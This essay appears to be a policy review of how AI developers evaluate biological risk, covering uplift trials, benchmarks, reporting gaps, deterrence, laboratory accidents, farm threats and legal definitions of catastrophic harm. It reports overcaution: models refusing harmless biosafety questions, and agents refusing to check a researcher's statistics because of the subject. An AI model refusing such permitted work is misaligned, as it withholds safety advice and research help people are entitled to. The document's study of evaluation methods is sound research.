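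The Forum calls its concerns preliminary, and much of the brief is about what agents "may" do. It does cite a RAND study from June in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools in initial tests. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) also found that coding agents had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt biological AI models from published papers. If agents can recreate a tool, keeping the original private offers less protection. But in August Steph Guerra, who led a different RAND report, said of AI in biology as a whole that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

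The Forum wants evaluations to cover agents and tools used together. A chatbot might be poor at designing proteins, and a design tool might be too difficult for an untrained person to operate. Each could pass a separate test even if the combination were dangerous. OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated laboratory is a step toward this kind of evaluation.

Some researchers would rather set limits on the tools themselves. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), published in December, Allison Berke, Jeffrey Lee and four RAND colleagues propose an "if-then" framework. It links hazardous capabilities in biological tools to risk thresholds and matches those thresholds with policy responses, including steps governments can take in advance. They write that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances in this technology.

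Unlike most company thresholds, one based on what a tool can do applies no matter who uses it, so nobody has to guess who the attacker will be. Experts at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported if-then thresholds and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable signs of risk. On that view, adding a long list of new attackers to the tests would be a mistake. The right response still depends partly on the user, though, because restricting access to a tool might stop an amateur but not a government laboratory that could build its own.

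### States and deterrence

Many security specialists doubt that safeguards on AI models would stop a government. The RAND report that Guerra led sorts possible attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose research in AI and the life sciences is close to America's. It considers only events at least ten times as severe as the Covid-19 pandemic. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop an untrained individual but is unlikely to stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. It adds that ideologically driven groups are easier to disrupt than to deter.

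States have had reasons not to use biological weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) considered large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, though it noted that the US State Department was concerned about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that the weapons inspire disgust and can backfire on the country that uses them, but warns that this account of state restraint is becoming outdated.

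Better public health can also deter an attack, because a government has less reason to start an epidemic if it expects the target country to contain the disease quickly. Owens notes that the RAND report treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, and the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* bases a national strategy on a similar idea. Unlike a filter on a chatbot, better public health would also help in a natural outbreak.

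A government can train its own model or download an open one, which is good reason not to rely on refusals to stop a state. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) considers company safeguards insufficient for this reason, even if developers keep strengthening them.

Deterrence is a weaker reason not to test. If a new model could save a weapons programme years of work, other governments would want to know, even if the developer could do nothing to prevent it. Deterrence also requires a victim to identify the attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that agents might make detection and attribution harder. Threats of retaliation may not deter a terrorist group with an apocalyptic ideology. Of the actors that companies have tested least, organised groups are probably the ones against which safeguards on AI models could do the most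 good, because few of them could train an advanced model of their own, although they could still download an open one.

### Accidents

Deterrence does not prevent accidents, because the people who cause them mean no harm. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Sudarshan and Hersman argue that work on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to accidents.

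Laboratory accidents already happen in both legitimate research and weapons programmes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected farms in southern England, and investigators traced it to a nearby laboratory site that worked on the virus. Company tests would not cover a case like the second, both because it was an accident and because it affected cattle rather than people.

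GovAI expects AI to increase the amount and speed of biological work. If the accident rate per experiment stayed the same, doubling the number of experiments would roughly double the number of accidents. Good advice from a model might lower the rate, but AI may also spread the work to what GovAI calls "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories. These actors often lack the safety procedures of an established institution. Their intentions are harmless or unclear, so companies leave them out of their threat models.

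Most laboratory accidents do little damage, and GovAI acknowledges that deliberate misuse, though rarer, is often more severe. It describes biosafety as a foundation for other defences, not a replacement for measures against catastrophic attacks. A developer with a small budget could therefore reasonably put pandemics first. But a very serious accident is still possible, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that simulated one, with 119 participants including senior US government officials. In the scenario, a virus generated by AI escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The exercises were not meant to show how likely this is, but they combined an accident with several kinds of attacker, which company tests do not do.

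Developers could not reuse their existing tests unchanged to study accidents. A wrong answer is reassuring in a test for misuse because it would slow an attacker down, but the same answer could lead to an infection in a working laboratory. Refusals can also be harmful. Some models refuse harmless questions about biosafety, which keeps safety advice from people who need it. A test for accidents would have to measure whether a model notices that a plan is unsafe and gives correct advice about it.

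GovAI wants users to show that they meet biosafety standards before they get access to models with high-risk biological abilities. It also proposes that insurers, funders and investors check compliance with those standards, and that automated laboratories follow rules on containment and when to halt an experiment. None of its four priorities is a test of an AI model. Some of the measures would also make misuse harder, because work that avoids the normal safety procedures would stand out.

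GovAI's remaining proposal is a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI. It could be the most useful of the four for testing, because developers could learn from the records which kinds of bad advice lead to accidents and then write tests based on real cases.

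## The case that better measurement matters more than more scenarios

Every threat that critics want to add, from cattle disease to laboratory accidents, would need its own tests, and developers would probably build them much as they built the existing ones. Some researchers think this would achieve little, because they doubt that the current tests measure real danger well even in the most studied case, a novice working with a human virus. They think a developer would learn more by improving those tests than by writing the same kind of questions about threats to wheat.

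### Early studies and the missing steps

Peppin and colleagues made this argument in a 2024 preprint, published in final form in 2025. They examined four early experiments on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks, including the MIT and RAND studies that the Danish biosecurity centre cites. The MIT researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but every group of students had a chatbot, so nobody could tell how far they would have got with only a search engine.

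Later studies added a comparison group with only the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants, and OpenAI's had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither found a statistically significant difference between groups. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge whether chance could explain it. A 2026 comparison of such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, lists Anthropic's as a trial with 30 experts and no significant effect.

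These studies were also less independent than they look. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and then graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial.

Peppin and colleagues mainly objected that the studies left out the steps after a written plan. An attacker still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, and the researchers knew of no experiment that connected better information to any of these steps. The connection matters because the people who need a chatbot to write a plan may also be the ones who would fail in the laboratory. If so, a model could triple the number of good plans and hardly change the number of successful attacks.

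They therefore recommended "whole-chain" analysis, which follows a threat through all its stages to find where AI makes a difference, and also wanted controlled experiments under realistic conditions. They noticed that AI safety researchers and specialists in biological risk management rarely cited each other's work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio describes one part of the chain, the operational side of weapons development, as less well understood than the laboratory side, which most tests cover.

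Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the AI models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but they warned against using that finding to dismiss future risks. Developers soon stopped giving the same assurance, and the finding is now out of date. Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in December OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, Transformer reported.

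The criticism of the methods has held up better. Anthropic was still "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The companies became more cautious without having measured a danger, because they could no longer rule one out.

### What a high score means

For *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed what eight developers had published about biological testing. Benchmarks made up around 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they ran any biological tests.

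Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, and they are the only tests that allow numerical comparisons between companies and over time. But a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, while one that answers them well may or may not be. Ho and Berg point out, for example, that ProtocolQA asks models to find errors deliberately added to published procedures, but a real user could look up the correct version.

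By the time of their review, models had near-perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks, so most results were ambiguous. Harder questions help only temporarily. In 2026, SecureBio assessed an unreleased model and found that it beat all the expert scores on knowledge tests. Its results were strong but less conclusive on tests that required it to carry out tasks on a computer.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Older benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of daily lab work. The new tasks are more realistic, but the model still works alone, so they cannot show how much it would help a person.

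Ho and Berg considered two objections from sceptics of AI-enabled attacks: that laboratory work depends on physical skills people learn only by practice, and that an attacker needs equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The existing tests barely addressed either objection. But Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be exaggerating the importance of physical skill, since virologists discussing the risks do not single it out as the main obstacle. They also thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards. The tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could now make weapons, but they had made it plausible, and collecting better evidence would take longer than a product release allows.

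This autumn Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, returned to the problem in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026). He reviews a literature of hundreds of papers and asks what the tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of risk. He asked AI agents to check his statistics against his sources, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand. The safeguards that these tests helped to justify can therefore hinder researchers trying to improve the tests.

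### Gaps in what companies report

Outsiders cannot judge a test if they do not know how the company ran it. STREAM is a checklist of what a company should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks, such as the number of questions, the grading method and the performance of human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the checklist with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports, which predated the checklist, were better than the industry's usual standard because they were among the most detailed available.

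Of 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, fully described how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a company that has not said in advance what result would worry it can explain away almost any score.

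Two examples show how much such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with a single right answer to each question. When SecureBio gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. In the second example, Google DeepMind published a chart that compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the chart and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the rest.

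Neither correction required a new experiment. Reed and colleagues concluded that companies could improve quickly by copying one another, since each report contained useful details that the others lacked. Their comparison did not cover red-teaming or uplift trials, which outsiders often know even less about.

### A written trial

An uplift trial adds to a benchmark by measuring people's work rather than the model's. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a ratio of 1.70 for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.

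That comparison lists Anthropic's analysis as descriptive, meaning that it consists of the ratios themselves and not a statistical test. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group:

Uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The averages of 63% and 25% give a ratio of about 2.5, which is below Anthropic's warning level of 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22% instead, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the warning level. A difference of three percentage points could easily come from which people happened to be in the group.

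Ho and Berg also found that Anthropic's threshold may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic had said that a ratio of five between the two groups' scores would indicate significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so the other group would have had to average 125%. Scores might have been able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the range nor the marking scheme. Some secrecy about a marking scheme for weapons plans is reasonable, but publishing the highest possible score would pose little danger.

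Anthropic sensibly did not rely on the ratio alone. But if a company can't say how much chance might have affected the result, the evidence doesn't support setting a warning level to a decimal place.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers then tested whether such a model could help a beginner do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result, and METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the researchers. Active Site, which ran the study, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in the field.

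The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

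Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

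The rest of the data is more favourable to AI. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked.

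Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it makes better use of the data. The AI models of mid-2025 most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

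The trial had trouble detecting smaller effects because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

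### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Sceptics could read the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot cannot teach, and some of the evidence fits that reading. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

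Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another explanation for part of it. One task included a computer-only step, choosing the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as having chosen correctly, yet only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones, so poor hands-on skill did not explain all of the failures. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method on their last attempt, so the success rate for the physical work could have been as high as 41%.

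The models had often given wrong advice at this step. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. This is uncertain because some participants who chose wrongly would have failed at the physical work anyway.

The reanalysis also supports detailed measurement. If Active Site had recorded only who finished, nobody could have told whether failures came from bad advice or poor technique. The difference matters because better models can correct bad advice within months.

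### The same models in three kinds of test

A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave 57 novices benchmark questions or programming tasks in biology. Those with access to AI models, including Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that inexperienced users don't make full use of a model's ability.

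Opus 4 was also the model in Anthropic's main written result and one of the models available in the laboratory trial, so comparing the three studies gives a rough idea of how the apparent benefit changes with the method.

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | Result with AI ÷ result without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) | Accuracy of novices' answers | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
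| Written plan (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*) | Graders' marks | 2.53 | Ratio only |
| Laboratory, typical task (Hong and colleagues) | Chance of success, estimated after the trial | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Laboratory, main measure (Hong and colleagues) | Share completing all three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The estimated benefit shrinks as the test gets closer to physical work, although these ratios are not directly comparable. The tasks and participants differed, and a score for a plan is different from a finished experiment. A company that published only the first ratio would give a very different impression from one that published only the last.

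The laboratory trial may overstate what a novice could do alone, because Active Site supplied the room, equipment and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a determined attacker might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their findings as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and specialised tools have appeared since.

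Estimating risk would take more than a reliable measurement of laboratory uplift. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate, like Righetti's conversion of test results into expected deaths, depends on judgements about motive and opportunity that laboratory experiments cannot test.

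### Smaller and newer trials

The other laboratory trials have been very small. One by Anthropic in 2025 had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a basic task, five of them with an AI model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) presents this as a pilot study and notes that such experiments can take months to plan and run. The results somewhat favoured the AI group, but with five people in each group, one participant's poor performance could have reversed them.

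The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, have also backed a large laboratory study, which is probably the Active Site trial. The design described in the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, with novices, two groups and a multi-step laboratory procedure, matches that trial, and Hong and colleagues name both organisations as its funders. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. Because the Forum's members include the companies whose models were tested, the advance registration and blind judging are particularly valuable.

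The newest trial, described in the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), is a small written study in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection states that the study is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

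Reflection compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet, to find out what releasing Beam would add to the help already available. With this baseline, Beam could show no uplift even if both models helped novices a great deal. Anthropic's ratio and Reflection's result are both called uplift, but they measure different things and are not directly comparable.

### Precision about a single scenario

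None of these trials covered livestock, crops or accidents, and the laboratory trials all used novices. Critics of the narrow focus can therefore object that even a perfect measurement of one threat would leave the others as uncertain as before. Reflection concedes that its own study covered a single pathogen and may not apply to other threats.

The objection is strongest when a reassuring result depends on who is using the model. Novices in the Active Site trial struggled because they lacked experience and could not recognise bad advice. A trained microbiologist who wanted to cause harm would have neither problem, and would already have the laboratory access that sceptics consider a major obstacle. Accidents, too, happen to people who already have equipment and materials. The trial therefore gives a company grounds for reassurance only about novices using the models of 2025.

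Whole-chain analysis requires more than one scenario. Following a threat from intention to harm means deciding who is acting and what they want to damage, and a step that is difficult in an attack on people may be easy in an attack on cattle. A developer who followed Peppin and colleagues' advice would therefore examine several chains, at least to find out where they differ.

Testing more scenarios also takes a lot of work. The Active Site trial took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time and did not settle its main question. No company will repeat that for a dozen scenarios with every new model. The practical way to cover more threats is to write more benchmarks, but these have the weakness that Ho and Berg described. For example, the Forum's AI Safety Fund has funded a set of about 1,000 questions and requests concerning bacteria. This extends testing beyond viruses, but a high score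 on it would be as hard to interpret as a high score on the older tests.

Even so, a poor score on a crop disease benchmark would be good evidence that a model offers little help, and a high score would at least help the developer decide what to investigate next.

Some improvements in measurement cost almost nothing and apply to any scenario. A company can publish the expert score beside the model's, or state in advance what result would change its conclusion, whether the test is about influenza or wheat. Expensive trials can also make cheap tests more useful. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many laboratory failures to a step that doesn't require a laboratory, so developers can now check it cheaply in each new model. But a link between cheap tests and laboratory results that holds for viruses may not hold for plant disease, and finding out would require at least one trial with plants.

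## What divides these views

Critics and defenders of the current tests disagree about whether tests built around human viruses also give warning of other threats. A trial with plants would help answer that question. People also disagree about which harms a developer should count as severe, which is partly a matter of values, and about how much AI adds to each danger, which depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

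### Virus tests as a stand-in for other threats

Much laboratory skill carries over from human viruses to those of animals and plants. Training that makes an AI model better at virology also usually makes it better at other sciences. If both points hold for animal and plant disease, a developer can learn most of what it needs from a virology test, and a separate test on cattle or wheat diseases would largely repeat the result.

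Hersman and Nelson reject this reasoning for the threats they discuss. They point out that making the nerve agent sarin takes entirely different technical steps from making a virus. This is convincing for chemical weapons. Viruses also cause foot-and-mouth disease and African swine fever, however, so the argument is less convincing for livestock disease, which their essay doesn't discuss. Crop disease is probably somewhere in between, because fungi cause much of it and the people who study it know about agriculture rather than medicine.

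OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on the kind of stand-in that Hersman and Nelson criticise. It prioritises biological tests and uses the results as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category, on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe. Severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't affect whether a biology score predicts skill in chemistry.

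When virology scores are a poor proxy for agricultural risk, the consequences depend on the direction of the error. A company that relies on them may add unnecessary safeguards to a model that is strong on viruses but weak on crops, or miss a danger in a model that is stronger on crops. Missing a danger matters less than it used to for leading models, because developers already treat many of them as dangerous. Anthropic, for example, acts as though its best models have reached its lower biological threshold. At that point the virology tests have served their purpose, and protection for farms depends on whether the safeguards also cover animal and plant disease. A missed warning is more worrying for models still below the thresholds, including smaller ones that anybody can download.

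Published scores give only limited evidence of how well one biology test predicts another. GPT-6 Astra beat OpenAI's warning score on TroubleshootingBench but fell short of the one on ProtocolQA, although both tests ask a model to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI set the two warning scores separately, which may explain part of the difference. Still, if tests this similar can give different results, a virology score could easily be a poor guide to whether a model can help create threats to wheat. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities in general as "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at others that seem simpler.

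Researchers could get better evidence by giving a virology test and an animal disease test to the same 20 or 30 models and calculating how closely the scores correlate. The tests that OpenAI listed in September would not be enough for this, because none of them covers animal or plant disease. Including B3, the set of questions on bacteria, would at least extend the comparison beyond viruses.

Even a high correlation could mislead a company. With a correlation of 0.9, the virology scores would account for about 81% of the variation in the animal disease scores (0.9 squared). Much of that could come from the gap between very weak and very strong models, but a company needs to know about models close to its warning score, where the other 19% might be decisive. The relationship could also stop holding when a developer changes its training data. If a company removed papers on human viruses to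 make a model safer but left the veterinary journals in, the model's virology score would fall while its knowledge of animal disease might hardly change.

Counting the models that pass one test but fail the other would therefore be more useful. Researchers could write questions about animal and plant diseases in the same format as an existing virology test, ask vets and plant pathologists to answer them for comparison, and then test as many models as possible near the warning level. If no model passed the new test while failing the virology test, a company could reasonably drop the new one. If several did, farm threats would need a separate test. The result would apply only to the kinds of model compared, so someone would have to repeat the comparison when training methods changed.

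Hersman and Nelson see another obstacle to writing separate tests. AI companies lack the classified intelligence that would show which threats are realistic, and governments lack the companies' knowledge of models and suspicious users. They want partnerships in which people with security clearance can see both kinds of information. This is important for tests about states and terrorist groups, but probably less so for tests about farm disease, because vets and agriculture ministries have published a great deal about natural outbreaks.

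European rules ask developers to choose stand-ins carefully. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to this chapter agree that their evaluations will have "external validity", meaning that the results hold outside the test. They also agree to get at least as much out of a model as the attackers in their scenarios could.

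But the Code also lets a developer do without independent outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If all the benchmarks concern human viruses, a model that knew much more about animal disease than the reference model could meet the first condition. The other conditions should exclude such a model, but only if the developer has thought about animal disease.

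Evaluators are also more likely to use familiar tests when they are short of time. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 to test GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that followed GPT-6 Astra.

### Which harms count as severe

A company could accept that its virology tests miss threats to farms and still consider those threats too small to test for. That decision depends on how it defines severe harm, and the main definitions used by companies and in law differ widely.

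In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high on purpose and says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with new laws, has a much lower threshold. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

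Those figures resemble the ones in California's SB 53, which lawmakers passed in September 2025. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. For biology, the model must also have given expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

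The European Code sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. It begins with broad types of risk, such as risks to public health, safety and society as a whole. It then gives examples for companies to draw on, including major accidents and risks to the environment, non-human welfare and economic security.

| Text | Harm to people | Economic loss | Environment | Non-human welfare | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
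| *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Not named | Not named | Named |
| SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property | Not named | Not named | Not named |
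| RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Public health and safety, with no number | Economic security, with no number | Named | Named | Named |

Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic shows how much the wording matters. If someone had deliberately caused a similar epidemic with an AI model's help, the loss of about £8 billion would be far below OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". It would be well above the $1 billion threshold in California and New York, but those states count only property losses. The slaughtered animals were property, but most of the private loss was tourism revenue, and a court might not count income that a hotel never received.

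An epidemic like China's would be close to OpenAI's bar. The central estimate by You and colleagues was $111.2 billion, and their lowest and highest estimates as shares of GDP correspond to roughly $60 billion and $295 billion. Whether the epidemic met the bar could therefore depend on the pork price an economist assumed. Much of the loss was higher prices for shoppers, which are economic damage but hard to call property damage. But the pigs alone would probably be enough under the American laws. Even at a made-up price of $50 each, 43 million missing pigs would be worth more than $2 billion.

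California's lawmakers changed this part of the definition while working on the bill. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". By September, according to a later Assembly analysis, the number of people was 50 and the phrase was "damage to, or loss of, property". The earlier phrase might have covered lost income more easily, but the final law defines property as "tangible or intangible", so lawyers could still argue that it covers some purely financial losses. Both states exclude falls in the value of shares.

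The amphibian disease would probably not count under either state law or OpenAI's two definitions. Wild frogs usually have no owner and no market price, so the loss of 90 species adds nothing to a dollar total. The European Code is more likely to cover the disease, because it names the environment and non-human welfare and treats irreversible harm as a reason for concern. But a risk qualifies as systemic only if it significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale, and a company might doubt that a disease of wild frogs meets those conditions.

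A harm named in the Code has practical consequences only if a company puts it on its own list of risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies commit to writing scenarios and running model evaluations for each systemic risk they identify. The Code specifies four risks for every company to consider: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four and has no separate category for the environment or animals.

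OpenAI copied the phrase "attacks or accidents" into its description of CBRN risk, but the tiers it uses to measure that risk describe models that help make threats, not models whose bad advice could cause a laboratory accident.

These definitions also imply an exchange rate between money and lives, perhaps unintentionally. SB 53 equates $1 billion of property damage with 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $20 million a person. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its rate is $100 million a person. Economists who put a money value on preventing deaths often use a figure closer to $10 million. By that standard, a purely economic harm has to be about twice as large as a qualifying loss of life to meet SB 53's definition, and about ten times as large to meet OpenAI's.

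The definitions could change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework to classify that model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. From 2027, California's technology department must review several definitions in SB 53 every year, but these concern which models and developers the law covers and don't include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in the annual reports it must publish from 2028.

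No experiment can settle whether a species of frog is worth protecting for its own sake. Research can show how often ecological damage harms people, as Frank's study of bats and infant deaths did, and some cases would then fall under definitions that count only people and money. Whether to count the remaining cases is a choice, which companies could at least make openly. Stelling and colleagues recommend that a company state the largest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. Otherwise the company sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have difficulty checking what that tolerance is.

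### An example with invented numbers

A company that counts both deaths and farm losses still has to decide which tests to pay for. Besides severity, OpenAI asks whether a risk is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The choice between tests should therefore depend mainly on the loss that AI adds, which may be much smaller than the total loss from a disease.

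A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what people disagree about. Both probabilities in it refer to deliberate attacks, since AI help for attackers does not affect natural outbreaks.

Expected yearly loss = yearly chance × loss if it happens

Suppose a deliberate epidemic has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, or $10 billion a year if each life is valued at $10 million. Suppose an attack on farms has a 1-in-100 chance each year and would cost $20 billion. Its expected loss is $200 million a year, a fiftieth as much, even though the farm attack is a hundred times more likely.

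Loss added by AI = expected yearly loss × proportional rise in the chance

If AI raises the chance of the epidemic by a tenth, it adds $1 billion a year in expected losses. The same rise in the farm risk adds only $20 million. To add $1 billion, AI would have to make the farm attack six times as likely, from 1% to 6% a year. This is the simplest form of the argument for a narrow focus, and people can accept it and still think farms are important.

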